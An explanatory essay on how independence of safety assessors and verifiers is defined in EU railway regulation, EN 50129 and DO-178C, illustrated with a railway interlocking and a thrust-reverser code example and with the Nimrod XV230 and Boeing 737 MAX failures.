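Regulation 402/2013 applies when a railway company, manufacturer or other "proposer" makes a significant technical, operational or organizational change to the railway. The proposer must follow a set process for managing the risks and appoint an assessment body. Jovicic's *Explanatory Note on the CSM Assessment Body in Regulation (EU) N°402/2013*, guidance from the European Union Agency for Railways, says the body checks both that the proposer applied the process correctly and that the results are suitable. Other countries must accept the body's report without repeating the work if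 they use the system under the same conditions and with equivalent criteria for acceptable risk.

This assessment body does similar work to the EN 50129 assessor, but it must prove its competence and independence to get accredited by a national accreditation body or recognized by the state under equivalent requirements. Jovicic points out that the railway standards set requirements for their assessor but do not oblige the assessor to demonstrate compliance to any such authority. A proposer who needs both can appoint one accredited body for both roles, as long as it also has the competence that the standards require.

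The regulation borrows its criteria from ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, which recognizes three types of independence:

- **Type A** is a third party. It does not belong to an organization that designs, makes, supplies, owns, uses or maintains the items it inspects.
- **Type B** is a separate, identifiable part of such an organization and inspects only for its parent.
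- **Type C** also belongs to such an organization but may inspect for others. It needs internal safeguards that keep inspection apart from its other work.

A supplier's assessment centre could thus be type B if it served only the supplier, or type C if it also sold assessments to other companies. The regulation accepts all three types, but a body of any type must be independent at least of the design, risk assessment, manufacture, installation, operation and maintenance of the system it assesses.

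Jovicic defends the inclusion of type C because some fields of railway engineering have so few experts that a proposer may find none outside the industry. In such cases, "technical competence may be preferred to full independence". IEC 61508 gives competence the same priority, but with type C an accreditation body has also examined the experts' safeguards, so the proposer's word is not the only evidence for them.

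Notified bodies, which certify railway equipment against EU technical specifications, sometimes refused reports from type B and C bodies and demanded one from a third party. Jovicic (2022), in *Clarification Note on the acceptance by a NoBo of the results*, argues that these refusals breached EU law and duplicated the accreditor's work. The note is guidance, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The legal argument looks sound, but the refusals show that some specialists trusted accredited in-house bodies less than outside ones.

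The regulation has a gap because the proposer decides whether a change is significant, and the assessment body has no power to review that decision. A proposer who classes a change as not significant therefore avoids the independent assessment. The proposer must document its reasons, and the national safety authority can examine them during routine supervision, but by then the change may already be in use.

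### One interlocking from design to authorisation

Suppose a Dutch infrastructure manager wants to replace the relays at a junction with an electronic interlocking. As the proposer, it judges the change to be significant and appoints an assessment body accredited for signalling and for fitting new systems safely into the railway as a whole. The body begins work before the first risk results are available.

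Analysts then list the hazards. The worst is a green signal for a train whose route crosses another train's path, and the function that prevents it needs SIL 4. The supplier names the people in each role and has the validator report to its engineering director rather than the project manager. The assessment body should also check that the project's organization matches the SIL, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Recommendation for Use 01*.

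The designer assumes that the motor moving the points will confirm their position within two seconds. The verifier compares the design with the requirements, which also specify two seconds, and finds no error. The validator has to consider the conditions at the junction, so she tests a motor in freezing weather, and it takes three seconds. The designer changes the timing and adds a condition that maintenance staff must measure the motor's response time every autumn.

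EN 50129 calls this a safety-related application condition. The supplier must link it to a hazard, name who has to act on it, and pass it on to the operator or maintainer if safe operation depends on it. The need for the padlock at Buncefield was such a condition, and the supplier never communicated it. Requiring someone to either fulfil each condition or formally hand it on addresses that failure more directly than a more independent assessor would.

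The supplier collects its evidence in a safety case, which covers quality management, safety management and the technical safety of the design. The assessors cannot read everything in equal depth, so they concentrate on the risks they consider worst, regardless of how the proposer ranked those risks. They trace the collision hazard from the first analysis through to the test results. The agency advises that they need not tell the proposer their strategy in detail, because the proposer might then put effort only into the areas it expects them to examine.

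In this case the assessors discover that nobody at the infrastructure manager has agreed to measure the motors. They may report the problem but may not design the solution, which the infrastructure manager has to find itself. According to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Recommendation for Use NR 03*, advising the proposer on the system under assessment would compromise the assessors' independence. If the infrastructure manager rejects the finding, the assessors list it as an open issue in their final report.

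A notified body separately certifies whatever falls under EU technical specifications, and a designated body checks compliance with national rules. The infrastructure manager then declares in writing that it has controlled all identified hazards to an acceptable level. In the Netherlands, the infrastructure manager also applies for authorisation to bring signalling into use, according to Welledonker's *Safety Management*, an article from the consultancy Ricardo. The safety authority decides whether to grant the authorisation.

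The interlocking may first run under provisional approval, with extra precautions, while engineers complete tests in service. The duty holder and the supplier agree how long these tests last, taking account of how new and complex the system is. Novelty therefore leads to more testing under EN 50129, whereas under IEC 61508 it can require a more independent assessor.

### The 2026 edition and the meaning of independence

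CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026) is the new edition of EN 50129. The results of the formal vote were available by 13 March 2026. CENELEC approved the text on 20 April and published it in May, and the British edition followed on 31 May. National committees have until 31 May 2029 to withdraw conflicting standards, so the 2018 edition can remain in use alongside the new one for up to three years.

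The foreword lists the main technical changes, which concern tests in service, software tools, cybersecurity, electrical insulation and Basic Integrity, but not independence. However, a new sentence in the introduction allows different people and organizational structures to do the work "provided that independence of roles is respected". For software, the new edition refers to EN 50716 instead of its predecessor, EN 50128.

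CENELEC's public draft of November 2024 defines this independence as "freedom from involvement in the same intellectual, commercial or management entity". The 2018 edition uses the same wording, except that it has "and/or" where the draft has "or".

"Freedom from involvement" excludes people who advise the project or own part of the company, as well as employees. The phrase does not specify whether past involvement counts. "The same" does not specify which two roles are being compared, so a reader has to apply it separately to designer and verifier, designer and validator, and project team and assessor.

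The word "intellectual" is the most unusual part, because IEC 61508's degrees of independence have no equivalent. An intellectual entity most plausibly means a group of people who worked out the ideas behind a system together, which fits the aim of preventing shared misconceptions. "Commercial" and "management" correspond to the other aim, protecting people from financial pressure or pressure from a superior.

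"Entity" is the hardest word to apply. EN 50129 does not define it, but EN 50716 defines it as a person, group or organization that fulfils a role. The word must be able to mean part of a company, such as a team or a department, because the standards allow a supplier's designer and verifier to be independent of each other and also allow an in-house assessor. But departments of one company still share its profits, so this reading fits "management" much better than "commercial".

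The change from "and/or" to "or" removes an ambiguity. Under the old wording, a supplier could argue that two people were independent unless they shared all three kinds of entity. Being free from one thing or another normally means being free from each, so under the new wording a single shared entity should be enough to end independence. The committee may not have intended to change the meaning, because the draft made the same substitution in its unrelated definition of "function", and its foreword mentions closer alignment with the rules for drafting standards.

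The difference could still decide a hard case. A consultant might spend three months advising the supplier on how the interlocking should respond when points fail to lock, then two years later join a type A assessment body that is asked to assess the same interlocking. She would no longer earn anything from the supplier or answer to its managers, so she would be commercially and managerially free, but the design would contain her ideas. She would be independent on the loose reading of "and/or" but not on the natural reading of "or".

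She should not assess it. EN 50129 requires a judgement independent of the people who designed the system, and for this purpose she was one of them. If her advice was wrong, she is the person least likely to notice, even after two years away. Nor should she assess a later version of the interlocking if it kept her approach to points failures.

Her new employer can probably still take the job if she stays out of it, because the body itself never advised on the design. That argument is much weaker if she runs the body, since her staff would then be judging their superior's work. General teaching would also differ from advice on the design. The European Union Agency for Railways lets assessment bodies teach risk assessment to people on other projects, within the limits of their type. Type A bodies may not train people in how to carry it out.

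She may also be one of the few people who understand how the interlocking handles points failures, and the assessment would lose some competence if she were excluded. EN 50129 lets assessors choose their methods, including interviews, so they can question her as they would any other designer and then decide for themselves whether her advice was right.

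## DO-178C: independence required objective by objective

EN 50129 gives each person a role and keeps certain roles separate for a whole project, whereas DO-178C sets independence requirements for each objective. It lists up to 71 objectives for airborne software, such as showing that the source code complies with its requirements, and marks the ones that someone other than the author must check. An engineer can therefore be independent for one objective but not for another on the same project.

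RTCA, an American aviation standards body, published DO-178C in December 2011 together with its European counterpart EUROCAE, which calls its version ED-12C. In *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the European regulator EASA accepts the standard as a way to gain approval and expects applicants who use it to satisfy every objective for their software's level. Applicants may replace the activities the standard describes with others if the certification authority agrees, but the objectives and their independence marks stay the same.

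### The two meanings of independence

Annex A of DO-178C lists the objectives in ten tables, with a column for each software level from A, the most critical, to D. Level E has no objectives. An open circle means the developer must satisfy the objective, and a filled circle means the developer must satisfy it with independence.

The DO-178C glossary defines independence as a separation of responsibilities that ensures objective evaluation. For verification, someone other than the item's developer must check it, or a tool may do so if its check is equivalent to a human's. For quality assurance, independence also includes the authority to ensure corrective action.

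The people who judge the software and the people with formal authority are usually different. A verifier decides whether code is right, but DO-178C's definition of independence gives her no power to make the programmer change it. Quality assurance staff have that power, but their objectives mostly concern whether people followed the approved plans and standards. If the verifier and the programmer disagree about a line of code, quality assurance can insist that they resolve the problem as the plans require, but the engineers' manager may still decide who is right.

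Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* notes that the standard does not define independence any further, and refers readers to CAST-26, a paper by certification authorities. DO-248C, a companion document from RTCA, includes a discussion paper on independence. LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a white paper from a maker of verification tools, summarizes that discussion paper. Independence is meant to stop a single misinterpretation from affecting both the design and the check on it, so programmers should not write the tests that compare their own code with the low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from directly.

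They may write the tests based on high-level requirements, which describe what the software as a whole must do. According to the discussion paper, this is because people generally collaborate more when developing those requirements. That is reasonable in a large team, where several people will have argued about what each requirement means, but in a team of three, the programmer's misreading could easily end up in the tests too.

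### When a tool replaces the second person

The clause on tools suits checks that follow fixed rules. A program can search a million lines of code for variables with no starting value, and its results are not affected by fatigue or a wish to please the programmer. LDRA sells such tools, but its conclusion that qualified tools can provide independence without separate personnel fits the definition. The important condition is that the tool's check must be equivalent to the human check it replaces, because a tool that finds unset variables has not checked whether the code meets its requirements.

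Developers must also qualify a tool if they rely on its output without checking it. The tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5, depends on the level of the airborne software and on how the tool could cause harm.

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
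| Miss an error, when its output also justifies cutting other verification or development work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with no such effect on other work | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a study by two NASA researchers for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes what each of these levels involves. At TQL-5, the user defines what the tool must do and shows that the installed tool does it. An independent person reviews whether the work followed the plans but doesn't have to verify the tool. Independent verification is first required at TQL-2, where 16 objectives need independence, and TQL-1 adds 11 more.

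A checking tool can thus replace the independent reviewer of level A code without being independently verified itself. If that reviewer was the only independent reader, there may be no other check to catch an error the tool misses. The usual defence is that such a tool can miss errors but cannot put them into the aircraft. The clause would also matter if a developer proposed an AI model as the verifier.

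The rules on tools have needed clarification too. More than twelve years after the standard came out, EUROCAE (2024) released a paper on what independence means for a single tool-qualification objective. The paper is not official policy.

### Counting the objectives

Published sources differ on how many objectives need independence. Rapita Systems, another supplier of verification tools, lists 33 at level A, 21 at B, 8 at C and 5 at D. Other sources give 30, 18, 5 and 2. Counting the filled circles table by table supports the lower figures.

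| Annex A table | Objectives at level A | Independent at A | Independent at B | Independent at C | Independent at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-1: planning | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A-2: development | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A-3: verification of requirements | 7 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A-4: verification of design | 13 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A-5: verification of code and integration | 9 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
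| A-6: testing of the finished program | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A-7: verification of the verification results | 9 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A-8: configuration management | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A-9: quality assurance | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| A-10: liaison with the certification authority | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **71** | **30** | **18** | **5** | **2** |

Holloway and Graydon list the same 13 verification objectives for level B, and the five quality assurance objectives bring the total to 18. LDRA also finds objectives marked for independence only in Tables A-3 to A-7 and A-9.

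Rapita's figures are three too high at every level. Rapita most likely included the three objectives for liaison with the certification authority, which apply at all four levels. These objectives involve an outsider, but the annex does not mark them as requiring independence.

At levels C and D, only quality assurance has to be independent. Level D has two such objectives. One is to make sure the work followed the approved plans, and the other is a conformity review, a final check that the software and its records are complete and match. Level C adds three more: reviewing the plans and standards for consistency, making sure the work followed the standards, and making sure the project met its own conditions for moving between steps.

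Independent verification therefore starts at level B. Between levels C and A, the number of objectives rises only from 62 to 71, while the number requiring independence rises from 5 to 30. Most of the extra rigour at level A comes from having someone else do checks that level C also requires.

### One line of code at four levels

A thrust reverser redirects an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. Suppose the software may open it only when the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. The programmer writes:

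`if on_ground and lever_pulled: open_reverser()`

Opening the reverser in flight could destroy the aircraft, so a real safety assessment would probably assign this function to level A. But the same line can illustrate how the rules would differ at each level.

**At level D**, the team doesn't have to write low-level requirements, so nobody has to check the code against them. The team tests the finished program against the high-level requirements, and the programmer may write and run those tests. The standard has no objective for how much of the code the tests execute at this level.

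**At level C**, the team must write low-level requirements, and someone must check the source code against them. The programmer may do this check alone. The team also measures structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercise. Level C requires statement coverage, meaning the tests execute every statement at least once. A single test with the aircraft on the ground and the lever pulled is enough to cover this line.

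**At level B**, a second person must check the code against the low-level requirements, and someone other than the programmer must write the tests based on those requirements. Someone independent must also confirm the structural coverage, which now includes decision coverage. Decision coverage requires the whole expression after "if" to be true in at least one test and false in another. Two tests are enough, one with both conditions true and one with both false.

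**At level A**, the same code review still needs a second person, and the tests must achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). They must make each condition and the whole decision true at least once and false at least once, and show that each condition can change the result by itself. This line needs three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true.

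The extra tests matter if the programmer has typed "or" instead of "and".

| On the ground | Lever pulled | Correct code ("and") | Mistaken code ("or") | Levels whose minimum tests include this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Opens | Opens | A, B, C |
| No | No | Stays closed | Stays closed | B |
| Yes | No | Stays closed | Opens | A |
| No | Yes | Stays closed | Opens | A |

The mistaken code would pass the minimum tests for levels B and C, although it lets a pilot open the reverser in flight. The level A tests would reveal the mistake, and there are far fewer of them than would be needed to test every combination of conditions. For an expression with *n* separate conditions, MC/DC needs at least *n* + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, MC/DC needs at least 11 tests, compared with 1,024 for every combination.

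These are only minimums. Tests have to come from the requirements, and the requirement forbids the reverser to open in flight, so a sensible tester would try the lever in flight at any software level. A careful reviewer would probably also notice the "or". Coverage analysis helps find the cases that nobody thought to test.

But coverage analysis does not show whether a test's expected result is correct. A programmer who had misread the requirement as "or" would expect the reverser to open in the last two rows, so those tests would pass and coverage would be complete. An independent tester who worked out the expected results from the requirement would see the failure.

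Level A also requires independent checks of the test procedures, the test results and how well the tests cover the requirements. It adds a check on machine code that isn't traceable to the source code, such as instructions inserted by a compiler.

### How far away the second person has to be

Even at level A, the independent verifier can work for the same company as the programmer and report to the same manager, according to LDRA's summary of the discussion paper. They can also share a deadline and a bonus. In IEC 61508's terms, the verifier need only be an independent person, which would not be enough for an assessor at SIL 3 or 4.

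Two people might be enough for much of the work. If one engineer writes the code and another writes the tests, the glossary definition appears to allow the first to review the tests, because she did not develop them. The discussion paper is stricter about parameter data files, which hold settings that the software reads. One person creates the file, a different person verifies it, and another independent reviewer checks that the verification was done properly.

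DO-178C therefore requires more independent checks as the possible harm grows, while the other two standards change who may do the checking. DO-178C's approach is a good way to catch honest mistakes. A large program has thousands of requirements and code files, and a colleague who knows the project can review each one within days after it is finished. Sending every review to another company would probably delay many corrections.

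The rule protects much less against pressure from management. A manager who is behind schedule can pressure both the programmer and the verifier, and the verifier has no separate reporting line to anyone senior. Quality assurance can object if the team skips a review, but may not notice if the verifier reads too quickly. Some companies go further than the standard requires by creating separate verification teams or hiring outside ones. LDRA recommends considering both, but warns that the applicant remains responsible for a supplier's work.

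### Scrutiny by the certification authority

Pressure on the verifier is less dangerous if someone outside the company reviews the results. In aviation, that is mainly the job of the certification authority, such as the FAA in the United States or EASA in Europe. Under DO-178C's three liaison objectives, the applicant must establish communication with the authority, get its agreement on how the project will comply, and give it evidence that the project did comply. The applicant describes its approach in the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification.

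Authorities commonly review the work in four audits called stages of involvement. Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle* links the first to planning, the second to development and the third to verification. The fourth comes at the end, before approval. These audits come from the authorities' own review practice, so Annex A has no objectives for them.

In the thrust reverser project, auditors would examine the plans at the first audit, including who will verify whose work. At the second, they might trace the requirement about the lever to the line of code. They would look for a review record signed by someone other than the programmer. At the third, they would examine the tests for that line and the coverage analysis. The final audit would cover any remaining problems and the conformity review.

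An early audit is especially useful for independence, because a company can still reassign people at the planning stage. If auditors learn at the third stage that programmers wrote their own low-level tests, someone else may have to rewrite them. However, auditors check only samples, and they can tell from a signature who did a review but not how carefully.

The FAA delegates some of this work to designated engineering representatives, who determine on its behalf whether technical data comply with the rules. Some are consultants, and others work for the company applying for approval. The FAA can also authorize a whole unit within a manufacturer to make these determinations, an arrangement that drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed.

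Like the staff of railway suppliers' in-house assessment centres, the representatives know the product, and the FAA could not easily employ enough specialists to replace them. Unlike ordinary verifiers, they formally answer to the FAA for their findings, but the applicant still pays their salary or fee. How much outside scrutiny a system receives therefore depends heavily on how much the FAA delegates and how closely it supervises the representatives it has chosen.

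Annex A sets the same three liaison objectives for a level A flight control and a level D convenience function, though an authority can choose to examine the flight control more closely. Holloway and Graydon also mention anecdotal reports that the effort needed to gain approval varies. They suggest that one reason may be that assessors differ in how much proof they demand that the project's records are sound.

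### The argument behind the objectives

DO-178C contains little explanation of why meeting its objectives should make software safe enough to fly. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes all safety certification as scrutiny of an argument that evidence justifies certain claims. On this view, the argument behind DO-178C is mostly unwritten. Holloway had begun looking for it by 2012, and in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* examined what the standard assumes and what it claims about test coverage.

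The project grew into Explicate '78, which wrote out the whole argument as an assurance case, a structured argument that links a conclusion to the evidence for it. A safety case is one type of assurance case. Holloway and Graydon used the standard's own words where they could, and they finished reconstructing the argument before judging it. FAA experts reviewed successive versions.

The main conclusion is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. At level D, it rests on two claims:

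- the high-level requirements properly refine the system requirements given to the software team;
- the finished program properly implements those high-level requirements.

If both are true, the software is correct. Concluding that it is also safe requires assuming that the system requirements already include everything needed for safety. The software team does not have to show this, because a separate safety assessment of the aircraft system covers it.

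The two researchers add to the main argument what they call a confidence argument, which gives reasons to believe the evidence. Most of the independence requirements belong there. The main argument for level A repeats the one for level B, and everything new is in the confidence argument. Independent review therefore gives more reason to believe a record that the code matches its requirements, but adds no claim about how the thrust reverser behaves.

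How much a second person's review adds to confidence depends on whether that person makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a programmer's own review misses 20 of 100 errors, and a colleague typically misses one error in five. If the colleague's mistakes are unrelated to the programmer's, the colleague will find about 16 of the remaining 20 and leave four. If both learned the same wrong interpretation at the same meeting, the colleague may find none. DO-178C requires a different person but has no objective for checking whether the two are prone to the same mistakes.

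The reconstruction also shows that the standard offers little justification for its independence marks. For level B, Holloway and Graydon could only repeat an assertion from DO-248C about the potential benefits of independence. Committee members had generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but not on exactly why, and they agreed even less on why each objective belonged at a particular level. So there is no stated argument for why a second person must compare code with low-level requirements at level B, but with the software architecture only at level A. The choices may reflect good engineering judgement, but an outsider cannot check the reasoning.

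There are other weaknesses that no independent verifier can catch. Suppose the system requirements define "on the ground" as weight on both main wheels. An aircraft landing in a strong crosswind may touch down on one wheel first, so the reverser would stay closed when the pilot needed it. A verifier could still confirm that the code meets the requirement, and every test could pass.

DO-178C does provide one route back to the safety assessment. If the software team adds behaviour that no system requirement covers, it must report the addition to the safety analysts as a derived requirement. For example, the programmers might make the software assume that the aircraft is on the ground when a wheel sensor fails. The safety analysts could then point out that a sensor failure in flight would remove half of the protection against opening the reverser. At levels A and B, someone independent has to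 check that the team handled such additions properly, while at levels C and D the people who wrote the requirement may check this themselves.

The software level also comes from outside the standard. As LDRA explains, the aircraft development standard ARP4754B requires analysts to assess the severity of possible failures before development begins. If they wrongly put the thrust reverser at level D, the 25 independent verification objectives at level A would no longer apply, and neither would most of the other objectives. Nothing in Annex A requires an independent check of the level.

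The argument also assumes that the project's records are complete, consistent and unambiguous. Some objectives test parts of this assumption, but none directly requires anyone to show that the high-level or low-level requirements are complete.

The safety record is the best evidence that the approach works despite these gaps. In a 2015 paper that the FAA reprinted with the final report, published before the 737 MAX accidents, Holloway wrote that no fatal commercial aircraft accident had been attributed to a software failure. He also credited software with nearly eliminating crashes in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. But the record doesn't isolate the effect of independence, because the same software benefited from experienced engineers, extensive testing and outside approval. Holloway warned that without knowing the reasons for past success, it is hard to predict whether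 it will continue as software becomes more complex and autonomous.

Holloway and Graydon doubt that software development and safety assessment can stay separate as aircraft systems become more interconnected. They also caution against relying on DO-178C alone in fields where developers write their own requirements. In those fields, a second person could confirm that the software meets its requirements, but nobody outside the development team would have decided whether the requirements were the right ones.

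## Two failures of independent checking: Nimrod XV230 and the Boeing 737 MAX

All three standards rely on an independent checker to examine the evidence, and DO-178C also relies on someone else grading the hazard correctly beforehand. The Royal Air Force lost Nimrod XV230 in 2006 after an independent adviser approved its safety case without reading the reports behind it. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after Boeing underrated the danger of a flight-control function that the US regulator did not fully understand.

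### The fire on XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, had just refuelled from a tanker over southern Afghanistan when its crew received a fire warning. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) recounts that the pilots turned for Kandahar airfield at once. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that nobody on board could reach and that had no automatic extinguishers. Six minutes after the warning, the aircraft exploded at about 3,000 feet, killing all 14 people aboard.

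Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the official inquiry, which reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct. Pipes in that part of the aircraft could reach 400 °C. The executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the hazard to three design decisions. The manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969, added an air-conditioning unit that the duct fed in about 1979, and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

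Each decision may have looked acceptable by itself, because the danger came from putting fuel and hot metal close together. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused alarm. After the Nimrod had flown for 30 years, most of the people responsible for it took its record as proof that it was safe.

### How the safety case came to be accepted

The Nimrod's safety case was the best chance to find the hazard. Rules introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft, and work on the Nimrod's had already begun. Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance* says it ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000.

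BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturers, wrote the first two phases. Its customer, the Ministry of Defence team that managed the Nimrod fleet, wrote the third phase itself. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

BAE's analysts listed the hazard that later destroyed XV230, a fire involving the hot-air duct, as number H73, but they never properly assessed it. According to the Review, BAE left 40% of all the hazards "Open", meaning that work on them was unfinished, and 30% "Unclassified", meaning that they had no risk category. The two groups overlap, since H73 was in both. For many of these hazards, BAE recommended only further work.

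The safety case then passed through several hands:

1. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task. It deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards remained open or unclassified.
2. The ministry's team had put a fairly junior person in charge without adequate supervision. It did not read BAE's reports carefully, but signed off the work.
3. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting. It later signed off the work too, without having read any of BAE's reports.
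4. The ministry's team dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. According to the Review, this should have been a wake-up call, particularly for people with an unassessed duct hazard in their files.

BAE's concealment partly explains the failure. BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) accepts full responsibility for failings in how the company applied its own procedures. But BAE could conceal the unfinished work at a meeting only from people who had not read the documents. An adviser with no knowledge of fuel systems could have opened the hazard list and counted the unfinished entries.

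The Review found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes the Review's complaint that neither the ministry nor QinetiQ asked "some intelligent questions". Haddon-Cave later warned organizations not to outsource their thinking when they hire contractors.

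Budget pressure made the assumption more convenient. After a defence review in 1998, the ministry's logistics organization had a target of cutting its output costs by 20% in five years. A former senior officer told the inquiry that people who wanted promotion used to have to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 they had to be on top of their budgets. A finding that 40% of the hazards needed more work would have delayed the project and made it more expensive.

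### What independence QinetiQ had

QinetiQ would have passed most tests of independence while BAE was writing its reports. It was a separate company with its own managers, and it had not designed the aircraft or written the reports. Under IEC 61508, it was probably an independent organization. It advised the customer rather than the developer, much as in the National Academies committee's classical arrangement.

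QinetiQ's position weakened in the third phase, when its customer became an author of the safety case. If QinetiQ had objected to the "Tolerable" rating for H73, it would have been criticizing the work of the team that had hired it. The ministry's team kept QinetiQ as its adviser throughout, but QinetiQ was no longer financially independent of the author.

The ministry's team also never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case, and QinetiQ never clarified its own role. IEC 61508 requires an agreed assessment plan. Such a plan might have made it harder to sign without reading, because it would have listed what the assessor had to examine.

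Independence clearly failed on one dimension, shared assumptions. QinetiQ's staff seem to have believed, like everyone else, that an aircraft with 30 years of service had few undiscovered problems. But they could still have read the reports while believing this. The most direct explanation is that they did not do the work, and a more independent company that behaved the same way would have approved the same safety case.

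### How Boeing classified MCAS

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017 as a variant of an existing aircraft, the twelfth in the 737 family (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, 2020). The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes MCAS as a way to keep the handling consistent with earlier models.

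MCAS worked in manual flight with the flaps up. If a sensor on the fuselage indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make MCAS push the nose down in ordinary flight. When the pilots corrected this, MCAS could push it down again. FAA (2021) named both the reliance on one sensor and the repeated commands as safety issues.

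Lion Air flight 610 crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. MCAS was involved in both accidents.

Aircraft makers grade possible failures by the same categories that determine DO-178C's software levels, and three of them matter here.

| Category | Typical effect | Highest acceptable frequency per flight hour |
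|---|---|---|
| Major | More work for the crew and smaller safety margins | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, with serious injuries or a few deaths | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Usually the loss of the aircraft and many deaths | 10⁻⁹ |

Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because its analysts assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and begin to correct it within about four seconds, using controls they already knew. On that assumption, a false activation would only make the crew work harder.

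A 2012 simulator session provided evidence against the assumption. One of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic. Test pilots know the aircraft better than most airline crews do. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also set off other warnings, so the crews had to work out which of several apparent problems to deal with first.

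In 2016, after the early analysis, Boeing also extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, compared with 0.6 degrees in the original design. The classification for normal flight stayed at major.

### What followed from the classification

If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, it would almost certainly have had to abandon the single-sensor design, because certification practice does not allow a single failure to be catastrophic. The acceptable frequency of the failure would also have been 10,000 times lower. At the major level, a design that depended on one sensor could pass, and the engineers did not have to analyse the possible causes as deeply.

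The classification mattered less for the software. A function whose worst failure is classed as major needs only level C under DO-178C, which requires no independent verification. MCAS shared a computer with other functions, so its software may have had to meet a higher level anyway. But independent verifiers would probably have found little wrong, since the code did what its requirements specified and the mistake was in those requirements and the safety analysis behind them.

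A regulator is also unlikely to assign its scarce specialists to a function that looks familiar and only moderately dangerous. In June 2019 the FAA chartered an international panel to examine the certification, with members from the FAA, NASA and other countries' aviation authorities. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) summarizes the panel's conclusion that the FAA could not have properly assessed Boeing's proposed certification work on MCAS, because it did not know enough about the function and had only "limited involvement" in overseeing it.

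The US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* similarly found that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, more than a year and a half after certification. It also criticized FAA guidance for not adequately covering new technology in existing aircraft models. Calling the MAX a variant of an existing model was accurate, but it made MCAS, a new function, easier to overlook.

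The process was therefore partly circular, because Boeing's own estimate of how dangerous MCAS was helped determine how closely anyone outside Boeing examined it. IEC 61508 addresses circular checks by grading early assessments by the worst consequence. That might not have helped here, because Boeing understated the consequence itself by assuming that the pilots would recover.

### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

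Boeing held an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which allowed a unit within the company to make certification findings on the FAA's behalf. Boeing paid the unit's members and chose them, whereas under an older system the FAA had appointed individual representatives directly.

Suppose an engineer in the unit doubts the four-second assumption. Her duty to the FAA is to withhold her finding until somebody tests the assumption, but her managers at Boeing set her pay and want the certificate on schedule. She may still withhold the finding, at the risk of lower pay.

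Investigators found signs of this conflict. The international panel reported "undue pressures" on some members of the unit. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General concluded that the unit's process and structure "do not ensure ODA personnel are adequately independent". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's majority staff after an 18-month investigation, is the most critical of the official accounts. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the report's five main factors, along with production pressures, faulty assumptions and a culture of concealment.

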